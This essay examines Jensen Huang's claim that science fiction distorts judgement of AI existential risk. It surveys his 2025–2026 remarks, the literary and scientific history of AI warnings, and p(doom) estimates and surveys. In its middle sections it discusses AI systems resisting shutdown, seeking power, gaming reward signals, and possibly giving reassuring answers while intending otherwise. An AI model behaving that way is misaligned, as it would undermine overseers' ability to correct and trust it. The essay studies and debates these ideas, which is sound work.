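# Jensen Huang's claim that science fiction is unhelpful in judging AI's existential risk

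## What Huang said, and when

Jensen Huang is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the American chipmaker. He came to the United States as a child, speaking no English, and made processors for video games before he bet the company on AI, according to the Hoover Institution's notes on an interview with his biographer, Stephen Witt. Between 80 and 90 per cent of AI tools run on Nvidia hardware, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Man Behind the World's Most Coveted Microchip* (2025). Nvidia has become the most valuable company in the world, and its data-centre business took in $89 billion in one quarter of 2026, up 117% from a year earlier, according to figures carried by the share-trading platform Webull. Its customers include the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Nvidia is a major partner and supplier to OpenAI and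 Anthropic, as Axios noted when it interviewed Huang in July 2026.

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head those two labs, have publicly warned that AI could end in catastrophe. Huang often says these warnings are wrong. In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, Hong (2026) describes him as the leading opponent of "doomerism", which comes from "doomer", Huang's dismissive word for people who give such warnings. Huang has "unusual influence" with the Trump administration, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026).

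An existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. This includes a world in which people survive but AI systems make every important decision and people can never regain control. Mass unemployment would not count, however severe. The distinction matters because Huang tends to reject forecasts of both together, and evidence that he is right about jobs would not settle the question of extinction. He told Axios that the end of humanity was "complete nonsense", and in the next sentence he used the same words for the forecast that AI will destroy half of American jobs.

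P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the informal name for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. The number means little unless the person specifies an outcome and a date. The podcaster Joe Rogan once asked Huang about Elon Musk's estimate, which TechSpot reported as a 20 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity. The journalist Ezra Klein later asked him about an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) describes that estimate as a 10 to 20 per cent chance of societal collapse. The two estimates are for different outcomes, and neither report gives a year by which the outcome would happen.

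### The No Priors remark

Huang's most quoted remark on the subject comes from No Priors, a technology podcast hosted by Sarah Guo and Elad Gil. The episode, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the "AI Bubble" Narrative* (2026), came out on 8 January 2026. Huang and the hosts open with greetings for Hanukkah, Christmas and the coming new year, so they probably recorded it in December 2025.

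The subject came up during a discussion of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt. One of the hosts described a view that Huang opposes, that a single company should own one model that does everything and America should not give it away. Huang replied that nobody has such a model or is close to having one. He calls it "God AI", a single system that understands human language, genomes, molecules, proteins and physics, all supremely well. He said it might come someday, but on "biblical scales" or "galactic scales" of time, and that industries that need AI now cannot wait for it. He then first used the phrase that later spread, saying it is "not helpful" to go from today's systems to God AI.

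Gil then observed that 2025 had been full of extreme claims about AI. Huang replied that they were "extremely hurtful", a phrase Tom's Hardware quoted in the headline of *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*. He said very well-respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative". He appreciated that many of his generation had grown up enjoying science fiction, "but it's not helpful" to people, the industry, society or governments.

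Huang explained his claim only in the case of governments. He said that many officials do not know the technology well, and that when "PhDs of this and CEOs of that" describe dystopian futures to them, one has to ask what the speakers intend. Gil asked whether he meant regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. Huang answered that he could not guess what the speakers had in mind, but a few sentences later he called their intentions "clearly deeply conflicted".

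He also said that people had talked two years earlier about slowing the industry down, but that it had sped up instead, producing models that reason better and tie their answers more firmly to facts. He concluded, "The first part of safety is performance," and has kept that view ever since. He thinks the first requirement for safe AI, as for a safe car, is that it works as advertised.

Huang's interview was milder than the quotation taken from it. According to Business Insider's report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'*, he named "the battle of narratives" between pessimists and optimists as one of his biggest takeaways from 2025 and said it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'* quotes him conceding that "a lot of very sensible things are being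 said". On this evidence, he was objecting to how much of the messaging is pessimistic. In a passage that TechSpot also quoted, he said that when "90% of the messaging" is about the end of the world, it scares people away from the investments that would make AI safer. The 90% seems to be a figure of speech, since neither outlet reports a count behind it.

### The June reprint

Many readers first saw these words five months later, when TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO, Jensen Huang* reprinted them on 6 June 2026. The headline presents them as a comment "on quantifying the existential risks posed by AI", but that phrase is TechRadar's, and in the passage Huang mentions no probability of catastrophe and no way of estimating one. He publicly disputed such numbers in September. TechRadar named the podcast but didn't date the episode, so a reader could easily mistake a remark from the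 turn of the year for a response to the news in June.

The article also treats two open letters as one. It names Musk, Altman and Bill Gates as signatories of a 2023 letter on the danger of human extinction from AI. Altman and Gates did sign that letter, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published in May 2023. Its single sentence ranks the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Musk did not sign it, but two months earlier he had signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, asking labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The error is small, but it obscures the fact that people who were building the technology signed the extinction statement, and that the statement did not call for anyone to stop.

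### From "not helpful" to "0% chance"

Huang's position hardened unevenly. A month before No Priors, he sounded both cautious and certain in a two-and-a-half-hour conversation with Rogan, which Axios covered on 3 December in *Nvidia CEO to Joe Rogan* (2025). He called an AI takeover "extremely unlikely", according to *AI Isn't Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia's CEO Tells Rogan* (Ticong, 2025), and when Rogan asked where the technology ultimately leads, he replied, "I'm not sure." He gave no direct answer on Musk's 20 per cent. Yet when Rogan raised the fear that people would lose control to a more capable AI, Huang told him, "It is not going to happen," as Wccftech reported.

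In the spring, Huang still praised the motives of people who warn about AI. At Nvidia's technology conference in March, somebody asked him how Anthropic could have better handled its contract negotiations with the Pentagon. He answered that the desire to warn people about the technology was "really terrific", but that scaring them was another matter (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering*, 2026). Around 1 May, he told the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank on technology and national security, that people who predict an AI apocalypse are trying to help. But he thought that some chief executives, "people who are like me", come to believe that they know everything (Ma, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*, 2026).

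In July, at the opening of a Texas plant that builds AI systems for Nvidia, Huang told Axios that Washington should not let "science fiction" shape policy. He made five more appearances in three weeks of September. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms* reported that he told governments at a G20 meeting in North Carolina that the "single worst outcome" was to be left behind. The next week Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huang spoke at a Goldman Sachs conference soon afterward, and Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) presented his words as a dismissal of AI fears in general. He was actually discussing alarm about cybersecurity, which he attributed to an industry with products to launch, and was not explaining why people fear extinction.

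Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Two days later, President Trump phoned Huang on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles and called the whole thing a hoax (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*). Huang was more careful that day. He praised Coxon's "great courage" and said that whistleblowers deserve a serious hearing (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). Within the week, he gave Coxon's "end of the decade" scenario a probability of zero in a television interview (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) has the fullest account of what he said there.

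| Date | Occasion | What Huang said | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | An AI takeover is "extremely unlikely" | Ticong |
| 8 January 2026 | No Priors podcast | The "science fiction narrative" is "not helpful" | No Priors |
| 19 March | Nvidia's technology conference | "Warning is good, scaring is less good" | Bloomberg Government |
| About 1 May | Special Competitive Studies Project | Scaring people about an existential threat is "ridiculous" | Ma |
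| 23 July | Axios interview | The end of humanity is "complete nonsense" | Axios |
| 2 September | G20 event | Governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" | Hong |
| 10 September | Goldman Sachs conference | "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" | Axios |
| 14 September | All-In Summit | Predictions that AI could end the world are "not grounded in science" | Scribner |
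| 20 September | CBS interview | "0% chance" that 2030 is the end of the world | Hong |
| 23 September | The Ezra Klein Show | "Enough predictions" | Scribner |

Both Huang's tone and the kind of claim he was making changed between January and September. Calling talk "not helpful" is a judgement about its effect on listeners, and a warning can be unhelpful but true. "Nonsense" and "0%" are claims about the world, which need a different kind of evidence. Huang tied the 0% to 2030, so it does not cover later years. He also may not have changed his mind. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, introducing Witt's biography in December 2025, wrote that Huang saw "zero risk" in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If that is right, in September he was stating more openly a belief he already held.

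Huang became more critical of the people who warn about AI. In March he called their motive "terrific", but on CBS he called them "irresponsible" and said they must have "ulterior reasons", although he added, much as he had in January, that he did not know what the reasons were. On No Priors he had wondered whether they wanted new regulations to suffocate startups, but on CBS he said they were not asking for more laws and wanted relief from the existing ones.

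Throughout, Huang kept saying that safety matters. He told the Special Competitive Studies Project that it was important to argue for guard rails. At the All-In Summit he said that companies should pause or pace their work if they feel "out of control", a larger concession than the headlines about him suggest, because it accepts that a lab could be in that state. On CBS he called concerns about safety legitimate and wanted development to go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". On 28 September Nvidia released software for containing AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Huang objects to the forecast of catastrophe and to the people who make it, but he has never argued that AI is harmless.

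### Seven claims

Taken together, these remarks make up an argument with several parts, and the parts do not stand or fall as one. Frightening talk could do harm while the danger was real. A chief executive could warn for selfish reasons and be right. Huang makes seven claims that need separate tests:

1. The warnings come from science fiction. He has used the label since January, though on No Priors he named no book or film.
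2. The probabilities have no basis in science. Of Hinton's figure he told Klein, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific."
3. No all-knowing AI is in sight. God AI "just doesn't exist", and he sees no researcher with a reasonable ability to create it.
4. Past predictions failed. He calls the doomers' track record "literally horrible", and his favourite example is Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists unnecessary, after which their number grew.
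5. Frightening talk does harm. He says that it deters investors from paying for safer AI and students from training as software engineers.
6. Safety is a matter of engineering. Better products, AI systems that monitor one another and the laws already in force will do more, in his view, than new rules against theoretical dangers.
7. Those who warn have ulterior motives, and chief executives who take their fears to governments are "advocating for themselves".

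## Whether the warnings come from science fiction

When Huang calls the warnings a "science fiction narrative", he could mean that people fear AI because they grew up with novels and films in which machines turn on their makers, or that they have no better evidence than those stories. He does not separate the two claims, but his remark on No Priors about a generation that enjoyed science fiction points to the first. In July 2026 he suggested a further cause, saying that people who speculate about machine consciousness or the "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, often do so to look intellectually superior, according to TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses* (2026).

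Even if the warnings did come from science fiction, the danger could still be real. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, feared that people would dismiss his views in a similar way. He was gay when British law made sex between men a crime, and in early 1952 he wrote to a friend that he feared people would use this syllogism: "Turing believes machines think. Turing lies with men. Therefore machines do not think." *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes the letter. The conclusion does not follow, because nothing about Turing's life affects what machines can do.

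The origin of a belief matters when the believer has no other grounds for it. A swimmer who realises that her fear of sharks comes entirely from *Jaws* has reason to distrust the fear. That gives her no reason to distrust a lifeguard who has counted the sharks. Huang's first claim therefore matters only if his second is also true, and checking the second requires reading what people who warn about AI have argued.

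### Two histories that cross

Huang has a good case on the history. Stories about artificial beings that turn on their makers go back at least to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), in which a scientist abandons the creature he has brought to life. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler applied Darwin's new theory of evolution to machinery in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He asked what creature would succeed man as ruler of the earth, and called for "war to the death" against machines. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints the passage. Butler reworked the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872).

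Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" for its manufactured workers, who rise up and exterminate humanity. Isaac Asimov, who began writing robot stories around 1940, gave his robots three built-in laws. The first forbids them to harm people, and many of the stories are about how the laws misfire. HAL, the spaceship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network starts a nuclear war to wipe out humanity.

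In the middle of this period, scientists began to argue that thinking machines could be dangerous, and Turing, the first to do so, borrowed openly from the novelists. In one of two talks for BBC radio in 1951, he said that a machine might think better than people do, and that this danger was "remote but not astronomically remote", by which he meant within a thousand years. In the other, he argued that machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. His mother recalled that he was fond of the novel in his late teens and that it "possibly set him to think" about building an intelligent machine.

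If she was right, a novel helped to inspire the research as well as the worry. Anyone who dismisses an idea because it came from fiction would then have to dismiss the idea of thinking machines along with the fear of them. Today's pessimists also cannot easily claim Turing as a predecessor. Gonçalves reads Turing's talks as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who dreaded losing their standing, and argues that Turing rather welcomed that prospect.

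Nine years later Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a case in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that depends much less on its literary references, although it has plenty. He cited Butler, and he used two tales to illustrate literal-mindedness, the habit of granting exactly what somebody asked for. In one, an enchanted broom nearly drowns the sorcerer's apprentice. In the other, "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

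Wiener's evidence came from programs that played draughts, and his argument does not depend on the stories of the broom and the monkey's paw. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat its programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen. Wiener reasoned that a learning machine can act faster than people can understand it, so they may notice a problem too late to stop it. He concluded that they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave the machine is the one they want. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles. A machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules for victory could win on points at the expense of the country's survival.

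I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, drafted the next step in 1963 and published it in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and repeating this would produce an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes his next remark, that it is curious how seldom this point comes up "outside of science fiction", and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. The remark helps Huang's case because it openly links the argument to science fiction. But Good was not predicting doom, since his paper opens by saying that the survival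 of man depends on building such a machine early.

Film-makers also took ideas from scientists. Good was a consultant to Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, according to Virginia Tech, where he later taught. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, advised Kubrick on whether a talking, sentient computer was plausible by that year, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Minsky, Marvin*. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel, used both men's names to explain how HAL thinks, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. A warning may therefore resemble *2001* because the film-makers had listened to scientists.

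The two histories are hardest to separate in the case of Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction novels. He first used the idea of the singularity in print in a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Ten years later he took the idea to a NASA symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) builds on Good's paper and names the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result. Vinge thought novelists had felt the problem first, because their most careful extrapolations kept leading to something they could not imagine. He cited Greg Bear's fiction to illustrate how fast change might come.

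Some of Vinge's reasoning doesn't depend on fiction. He rejected Asimov's laws on economic grounds, arguing that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, so competition would favour the more dangerous version. Other parts are closer to storytelling. To argue that nobody could lock up a superhuman mind, he asked readers to imagine themselves under house arrest, with guards who think a million times more slowly. That thought experiment makes escape seem plausible, but it isn't evidence that any real system would escape.

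### The argument without the stories

Since then the argument has become more abstract. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro summarizes his 2008 paper. A machine whose goal is to play good chess will play none if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It does not need to hate anyone or fear death. Omohundro adds that men have stood up in his lectures and shouted at him, though his nine-year-old nephew follows the logic easily.

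In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point. Some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different aims are likely to share them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bostrom's conclusion that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence.

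Another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, gave the fullest statement of the argument, in six premises about the period up to 2070. Thorstad (2026) sets them out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* in order to criticise them. The table paraphrases each premise and adds the usual grounds for it and a way to dispute it.

| Premise | Grounds for it | How a critic can reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people will be able to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, at a bearable cost | Progress in AI so far | Doubt that machines strong enough to overpower humanity are feasible in the period |
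| Incentives: they will have strong reasons to do so | An AI that carries out plans by itself can replace paid labour | Argue that buyers will prefer limited tools |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that share human goals will be much harder to build than ones that merely look good enough to use | Developers reward what they can measure, which differs from what they want | Point out that language models already grasp instructions and moral rules well |
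| Power-seeking: some systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people | Power helps with nearly every goal | Deny that an agent pursues whatever would be useful to it, at any cost |
| Disempowerment: this will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power | A superhuman agent would probably succeed | Argue that seizures of power would stay partial or that people would reverse them |
| Catastrophe: that outcome would be an existential catastrophe | People would have lost their future for good | Hold, as a few philosophers do, that a world without people need not be worse |

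This version of the argument needs all of its premises, so a critic can defeat it by refuting any one of them. The premises concern engineering, markets, the behaviour of trained systems and, in the last case, ethics, and none of them depends on a novel or a film. Huang appears to accept the second, since he told Axios that he expects a world with a trillion AI agents, as TechCentral.ie reported.

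Most of the philosophical dispute is about the third and fourth premises. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) worked out how much of instrumental convergence one can prove. He imagines an agent whose final goals are unknown. To represent this ignorance, he draws the agent's utility function (the numbers it assigns to possible outcomes) at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. The agent then chooses whatever gives it the highest expected utility.

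A small example with that assumption shows why such an agent tends to resist shutdown. Suppose that switching the agent off leads to outcome A, while leaving it on lets it choose later among *n* other outcomes. Each of the *n* + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. The agent will prefer to stay on unless A is its favourite, so it will do so with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 2/3 with two other outcomes and 10/11 with ten.

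The example also shows a limit of this reasoning. If one choice leaves A and B open and the other leaves C and D open, the two choices are equally likely to appeal to the agent, and knowing that agents like to keep their options open does not help predict which it will choose. Tarsney proved more generally that in many situations no suitable measure of power ranks the agent's options at all. He concluded that the claim of convergence contains "an element of truth" but may predict little, except for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which are the agents the warnings are about.

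A larger gap between this mathematics and the world is that companies train their systems towards goals they have chosen, rather than drawing goals at random. The calculation therefore describes a tendency that training would have to remove. The third premise is about whether developers can reliably remove it. Tarsney thinks that is unclear, and says he isn't sure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

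Thorstad is more sceptical. He separates three claims that people often run together: that power would help many agents to reach their goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the third supports the warnings, and it doesn't follow from the first. He writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Showing that an AI's goals will be slightly wrong isn't enough either, because a system that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea has the wrong goals but isn't a threat to anyone.

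He is right that the best-known experiments fall short. In one, a simulated agent that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. These were very simple systems, and Thorstad doubts that a model trained on most of human writing would make such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

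That last test is weak support, because a chatbot's account of what it would do may differ from what an agent does when its task rewards something else. As Thorstad himself mentions, a system with bad intentions would also have reason to give the same reassuring answer. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) cites several cases in which state-of-the-art AI systems, on the most straightforward interpretation, have shown convergent behaviour. But a system that resists shutdown in a test is still a long way from one that would disempower everybody. Nobody has proved or disproved the decisive step in the argument, though evidence about how trained systems behave as they become more capable could change that.

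### What stories do to judgement

Huang's complaint is stronger when applied to how people weigh these premises. Someone who has to judge whether a system would seize power, without any data, will rely on whatever comes to mind, which for most people is a film. One of the best statements of this problem comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone and who has done as much as anyone to spread the fear of AI. According to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, he coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk. He devoted an essay to it four years later.

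Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complains that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half of his listeners start by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov. He writes that, although they don't believe the films are true, they treat the events as if they had happened on another planet much like Earth, and ask whether history will repeat itself. But a film-maker chose those events because they were entertaining. A storyteller must also settle every detail and can never write "I don't know", and the details make a scenario feel more likely than it is.

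Stories also supply motives. Čapek's robots rebel as oppressed workers might, and Frankenstein's creature is lonely. Audiences can understand these characters because they resemble people, whereas Omohundro's chess machine resists being switched off without feeling anything about it. Yudkowsky argues that people who start from *The Matrix* picture armies and a contest of "us against them", and skip the question of what kinds of mind an AI could have. He admits making the mistake himself in a discussion of brain implants. Another person cited a character from a Vinge novel whose implants had not made him very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was arguing about a fictional person.

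So the complaint is fair, and people on both sides of the debate have reason to make it. But it doesn't favour Huang's conclusion, because fiction can make the danger look smaller as well as larger. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humankind dies out without warning, since they would be no fun to watch. Films instead show wars that people have some chance of winning.

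A listener who dismisses a warning just because it resembles a film is reasoning from fiction too. Huxiu's *黄仁勋为什么对“AI末日论”如此鄙夷* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why Huang so despises AI doomerism, reports that when Trump phoned Huang on stage in September, Huang answered that robots would not take over the world. Wiener's and Carlsmith's arguments, however, do not depend on robots.

Researchers know more about what stories about AI contain than about how much they change opinion. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, then at the University of Cambridge, sorted the themes of about 300 works, including non-fiction, into four hopes and four matching fears. The hope for dominance, for example, is matched with the fear of an uprising. Their classification shows which ideas people can draw on when they imagine AI, but not what any reader came to believe.

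Experiments on imagined futures are more relevant. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people used an AI system to imagine how a distant policy problem would affect their own lives. The problem felt closer to them afterwards, and the closer it felt, the more their attitudes differed from those of other participants. This link was stronger for satellites, on which few people have settled views, than for science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. Probably few people have settled views on human extinction through AI either, which would support Huang's worry about vivid scenarios. But the participants were imagining their own lives with a purpose-built tool, not watching a film about killer machines.

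Arguments also change people's views of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went on unimpeded, rose from 50 per cent before the event to 70 per cent after it. The estimates of people who knew least about the subject changed most. The audience had chosen to come and the study had no comparison group, so these figures are no guide to the views of the general public. The change may mean that people learned from arguments they had not met before, or that people with little knowledge are easy to sway. Either way, an increase in fear does not by itself show that fiction caused it.

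Fiction can also be useful if researchers treat it as a source of questions. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose simulating future technologies in experiments and measuring how people respond to controlled variations of them. They concede that the validity of such work is in serious doubt, since a simulated future may differ from the real one. Developers can similarly base a test on the film character HAL by letting an AI agent learn that somebody plans to switch it off and observing what it does. The test would provide evidence of the agent's actual behavior, although stories like HAL's are also in language models' training data and may influence the result.

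### Prometheus and the Book of Revelation

The commentary on Huxiu, which first appeared in a column of the Chinese news site Guancha, traces the origins of the warnings much further back than Huang does. Its author argues that the idea of a probability of extinction is a cultural inheritance, because it assumes that history has an end, and that this assumption comes from the Book of Revelation and the Last Judgement. The author also describes an inherited belief that knowledge is a theft and brings punishment, tracing it through the fruit in Eden, Prometheus chained to his rock for stealing fire, the golem of Jewish legend and *Frankenstein*, whose subtitle is *The Modern Prometheus*. Chinese legend, by contrast, honours Suiren, who taught people to make fire, and Yu, who controlled the floods. In those stories, technology is a practical problem, and good and evil lie in the people who use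 it.

This has some merit as cultural history, since talk of an AI apocalypse clearly echoes Revelation. But it fails as an argument against the risk, because people can estimate the probability of extinction without believing that history has a predetermined end, just as an astronomer can estimate the chance of a lethal asteroid. The estimate assumes only that a species can die out, as most species that ever lived have done.

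The Western tradition is also less gloomy than the commentary suggests. Mary Shelley's husband, Percy Shelley, wrote *Prometheus Unbound*, in which Prometheus, who stole fire, goes free and tyranny falls. Gonçalves compares Turing's hopes for intelligent machines to that poem. And if the Prometheus myth discredits the fear of AI, then the myths of Suiren and Yu equally discredit the confidence that engineers can manage it.

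The theory also doesn't fit the people involved very well. The author considers Huang's pragmatism consistent with the Chinese legends, but Huang has lived in the United States since childhood. And if the fear depended on a Christian idea of history, most Chinese scientists shouldn't share it. Yet Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences both signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. Two signatures are little evidence of opinion in China as a whole, but the Book of Revelation probably doesn't explain why either scientist signed.

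## How people put a number on the risk

Huang's case against numerical estimates of the risk is stronger than his case against science fiction. At the All-In Summit on 14 September 2026, he said that people had invented the percentages they quote for human extinction. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, gives his English words, "made up", in a headline that applies them to "worries" in general. In a longer account on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Huang is talking about attempts to quantify the extinction of civilisation. He complained that the public gets frightened when it hears that well-educated people who are called researchers and work in laboratories have made such a forecast.

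Huang had said something similar around 1 May, in his interview with the Special Competitive Studies Project. According to the small Vietnamese site index.vn, he called it "ridiculous" to claim that "there's 20% chance that it's existential". The site takes him to mean Musk's estimate. Ma's fuller report of the interview includes the word "ridiculous" but not the percentage.

Huang made his point best to Klein in September, when he said that a scientist's guess does not become science just because a scientist made it. Hinton, whose figure they were discussing, largely agrees. As Scribner noted, Hinton told CNN in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess" because there is too little evidence to calculate a precise probability.

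Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires by counting past fires, but human extinction would happen only once, so any figure for its risk has to express a degree of belief. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti worked out in the 1920s and 1930s how to give such a number a definite meaning. Suppose someone is offered a choice of two tickets for the same prize. One wins if the event happens, and the other wins if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she has no preference when ten of the balls are red, her probability for the event is 10 per cent. The comparison with the urn still makes sense for extinction, even though nobody could collect the prize.

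Huang is therefore right that nobody has measured these probabilities. They may still be useful, since a doctor's hunch about a patient is also a degree of belief and may be a good one. Their value depends on whether people arrive at them in a way that responds to evidence.

### Personal estimates

The simplest method is to ask someone for an estimate. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, publicly backed him and gave his own estimate of the risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed that estimate alongside several older ones. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) compared the episode with earlier resignations.

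| Person | Estimate | Outcome | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within ten years | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction, "catastrophe" or societal collapse, depending on the report | Not stated | Axios, Lichtenberg, Scribner |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | "Annihilation" | Not stated | Axios, index.vn |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Axios |
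| Jensen Huang | 0% | "The end of the world" | 2030 | Hong |

Only Hubinger and Huang specify both an outcome and a date. Three reports each attach Hinton's range to a different outcome. He was more exact on BBC radio in December 2024, when he gave 10 to 20 per cent for human extinction within thirty years. That differs from Hubinger's estimate, although headlines tend to treat the two as agreeing. Hubinger said "over" 10 per cent for one decade, and even a risk of exactly 10 per cent per decade, if it stayed constant, would come to 27 per cent over three decades.

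One person's estimates can differ widely depending on the outcome. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who joined its board in September, gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, a 20 per cent chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future in some way by then. A journalist could print any of the three as his p(doom). This September he said he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", according to Axios. That statement is conditional, so an overall probability would also depend on the chance that somebody builds it that way.

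These numbers are also vaguer than they look, because the same 10 per cent can come from someone who has no idea or from someone who has weighed the steps and reached that figure. Axios observes that inside a lab, a 10 per cent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas the public hears it as if an aircraft maker's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance of disaster. All the alarming figures in the table are round, which suggests that people choose them to convey how worried they are.

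Several similar estimates are also not the same as several independent measurements. Lichtenberg applies Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, to the September alarm. People who work in the same few companies, read one another's posts and quote one another's figures could settle on 10 to 20 per cent this way. He notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The agreement among Hinton, Musk and Hubinger is therefore weak evidence for their range, and the range's spread to 100 million screens adds no further evidence.

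### Surveys of researchers

A survey of thousands of people depends less on the views of a few famous people. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed researchers who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research. About 15 per cent of those contacted replied, or 2,778 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

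In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to about 16 per cent. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. About 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

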